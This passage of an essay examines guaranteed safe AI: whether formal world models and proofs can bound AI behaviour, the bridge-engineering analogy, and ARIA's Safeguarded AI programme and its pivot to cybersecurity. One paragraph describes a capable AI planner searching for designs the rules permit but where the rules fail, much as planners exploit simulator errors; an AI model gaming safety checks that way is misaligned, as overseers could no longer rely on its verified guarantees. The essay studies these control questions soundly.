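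The reply does weaken the claim that adequate world models are impossible in principle. If an AI system could reliably carry out long plans without correcting its course, whatever it was steering would have to be predictable, and people might learn to predict it too, though perhaps not in time.

### The precedent of bridges

Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as a precedent. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering has since cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Omohundro uses the same example to dispute Dickson's claim that proofs about the physical world can cover only rough approximations over short periods. He argues that the world has some five million bridges, many of which have stood for centuries, and that engineers build new ones with confidence because they know where their models are valid.

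Bridge engineering is strong evidence that models can support claims about the world. Engineers choose materials they have tested, calculate the loads and add a margin, without modelling the world in detail. A bridge is therefore partly a system built to match its model.

However, the low failure rate is known from counting collapses, and engineers learned much of what they know from earlier ones. There will be no comparable record of AI disasters, or at least nobody should want enough disasters to create one. The rate would also be too high for a system whose failure is catastrophic. At 0.4% per decade, 250 such systems would produce about one catastrophe every ten years.

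Bridge design rules also work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. In the discussion of Dickson's post, one critic remarked that an engineer who wanted a bridge to collapse could follow every modern design rule and still make it collapse. A capable planner that searches for designs permitted by the rules may find the ones where the rules fail, much as planners exploit errors in learned simulators. Omohundro accepts that present engineering practice would not withstand powerful adversaries, and wants proofs that cover every attack open to a specified class of them, which would require people to specify the class correctly.

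Omohundro gives the example of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed in 2024, killing six people, after a container ship lost power and struck one of its piers. Even a correct proof that the bridge could carry its traffic would not have ruled out the collapse if the proof's model omitted ship collisions.

### ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to turn guaranteed safe AI into working systems. It set aside £59 million for a programme first directed by Dalrymple and described on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" whose safety others can verify. The plan included tools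 for writing models and proofs, machine learning to use those tools, and applications.

In November 2025 ARIA stopped choosing teams for the second phase of the machine-learning part. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says this was because frontier models had improved faster than expected, so general-purpose AI would soon supply many of the capabilities the teams were meant to develop. Dalrymple had thought it more likely than not that no team would be selected. ARIA moved £18 million from this part to the tools, and said it believed in the vision as strongly as before.

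ARIA then cancelled the planned second call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes, and shifted that part of the programme towards cybersecurity. The applications were meant to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than general-purpose chat access. ARIA explained that progress had been so fast that it had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Projects from the first phase continue to their scheduled end.

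Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026, explaining that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, where Ammann thinks the need is urgent and the prospects are unusually good. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

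Neither reason concerns the difficulty of world models, and ARIA still funds research on them. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active work at Oxford on certifying AI agents "in the world" and at Bristol on a mathematical structure for world models. But under the new order of work, the first results will come from systems whose rules people wrote. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes the Keystone project, in which researchers are building verified software for running language models. One danger they have in mind is a failure to separate the queries of different customers who share a processor. The 2026 funding call also offers money for adversarial evaluation, in which some teams attack what others have verified.

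Ammann's thesis also limits its claims. For planning tools in energy, transport or medicine, it promises recommendations with "checkable guarantees relative to a formal model". For climate, epidemics and the wider economy, where causes are uncertain, it suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A consistent epidemic model can still have the wrong infection rate.

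The thesis also discusses Dickson's question of how a machine's owner can know that a proof describes that machine and not another. Dickson expected this to require continuous physical inspection. Ammann lists it as an open problem and points to existing work on supply-chain security and on cryptographic methods that let one party check a claim without seeing the private data behind it.

In one of the application projects, a team led by the start-up HASH modelled pharmaceutical supply chains by interviewing more than 80 people who work in them and building a library of mathematical models of the processes. Any proof about those models will cover only the kinds of disruption that the interviewees described or the modellers added, but an AI system that reroutes medicines could cause kinds that none of them had seen.
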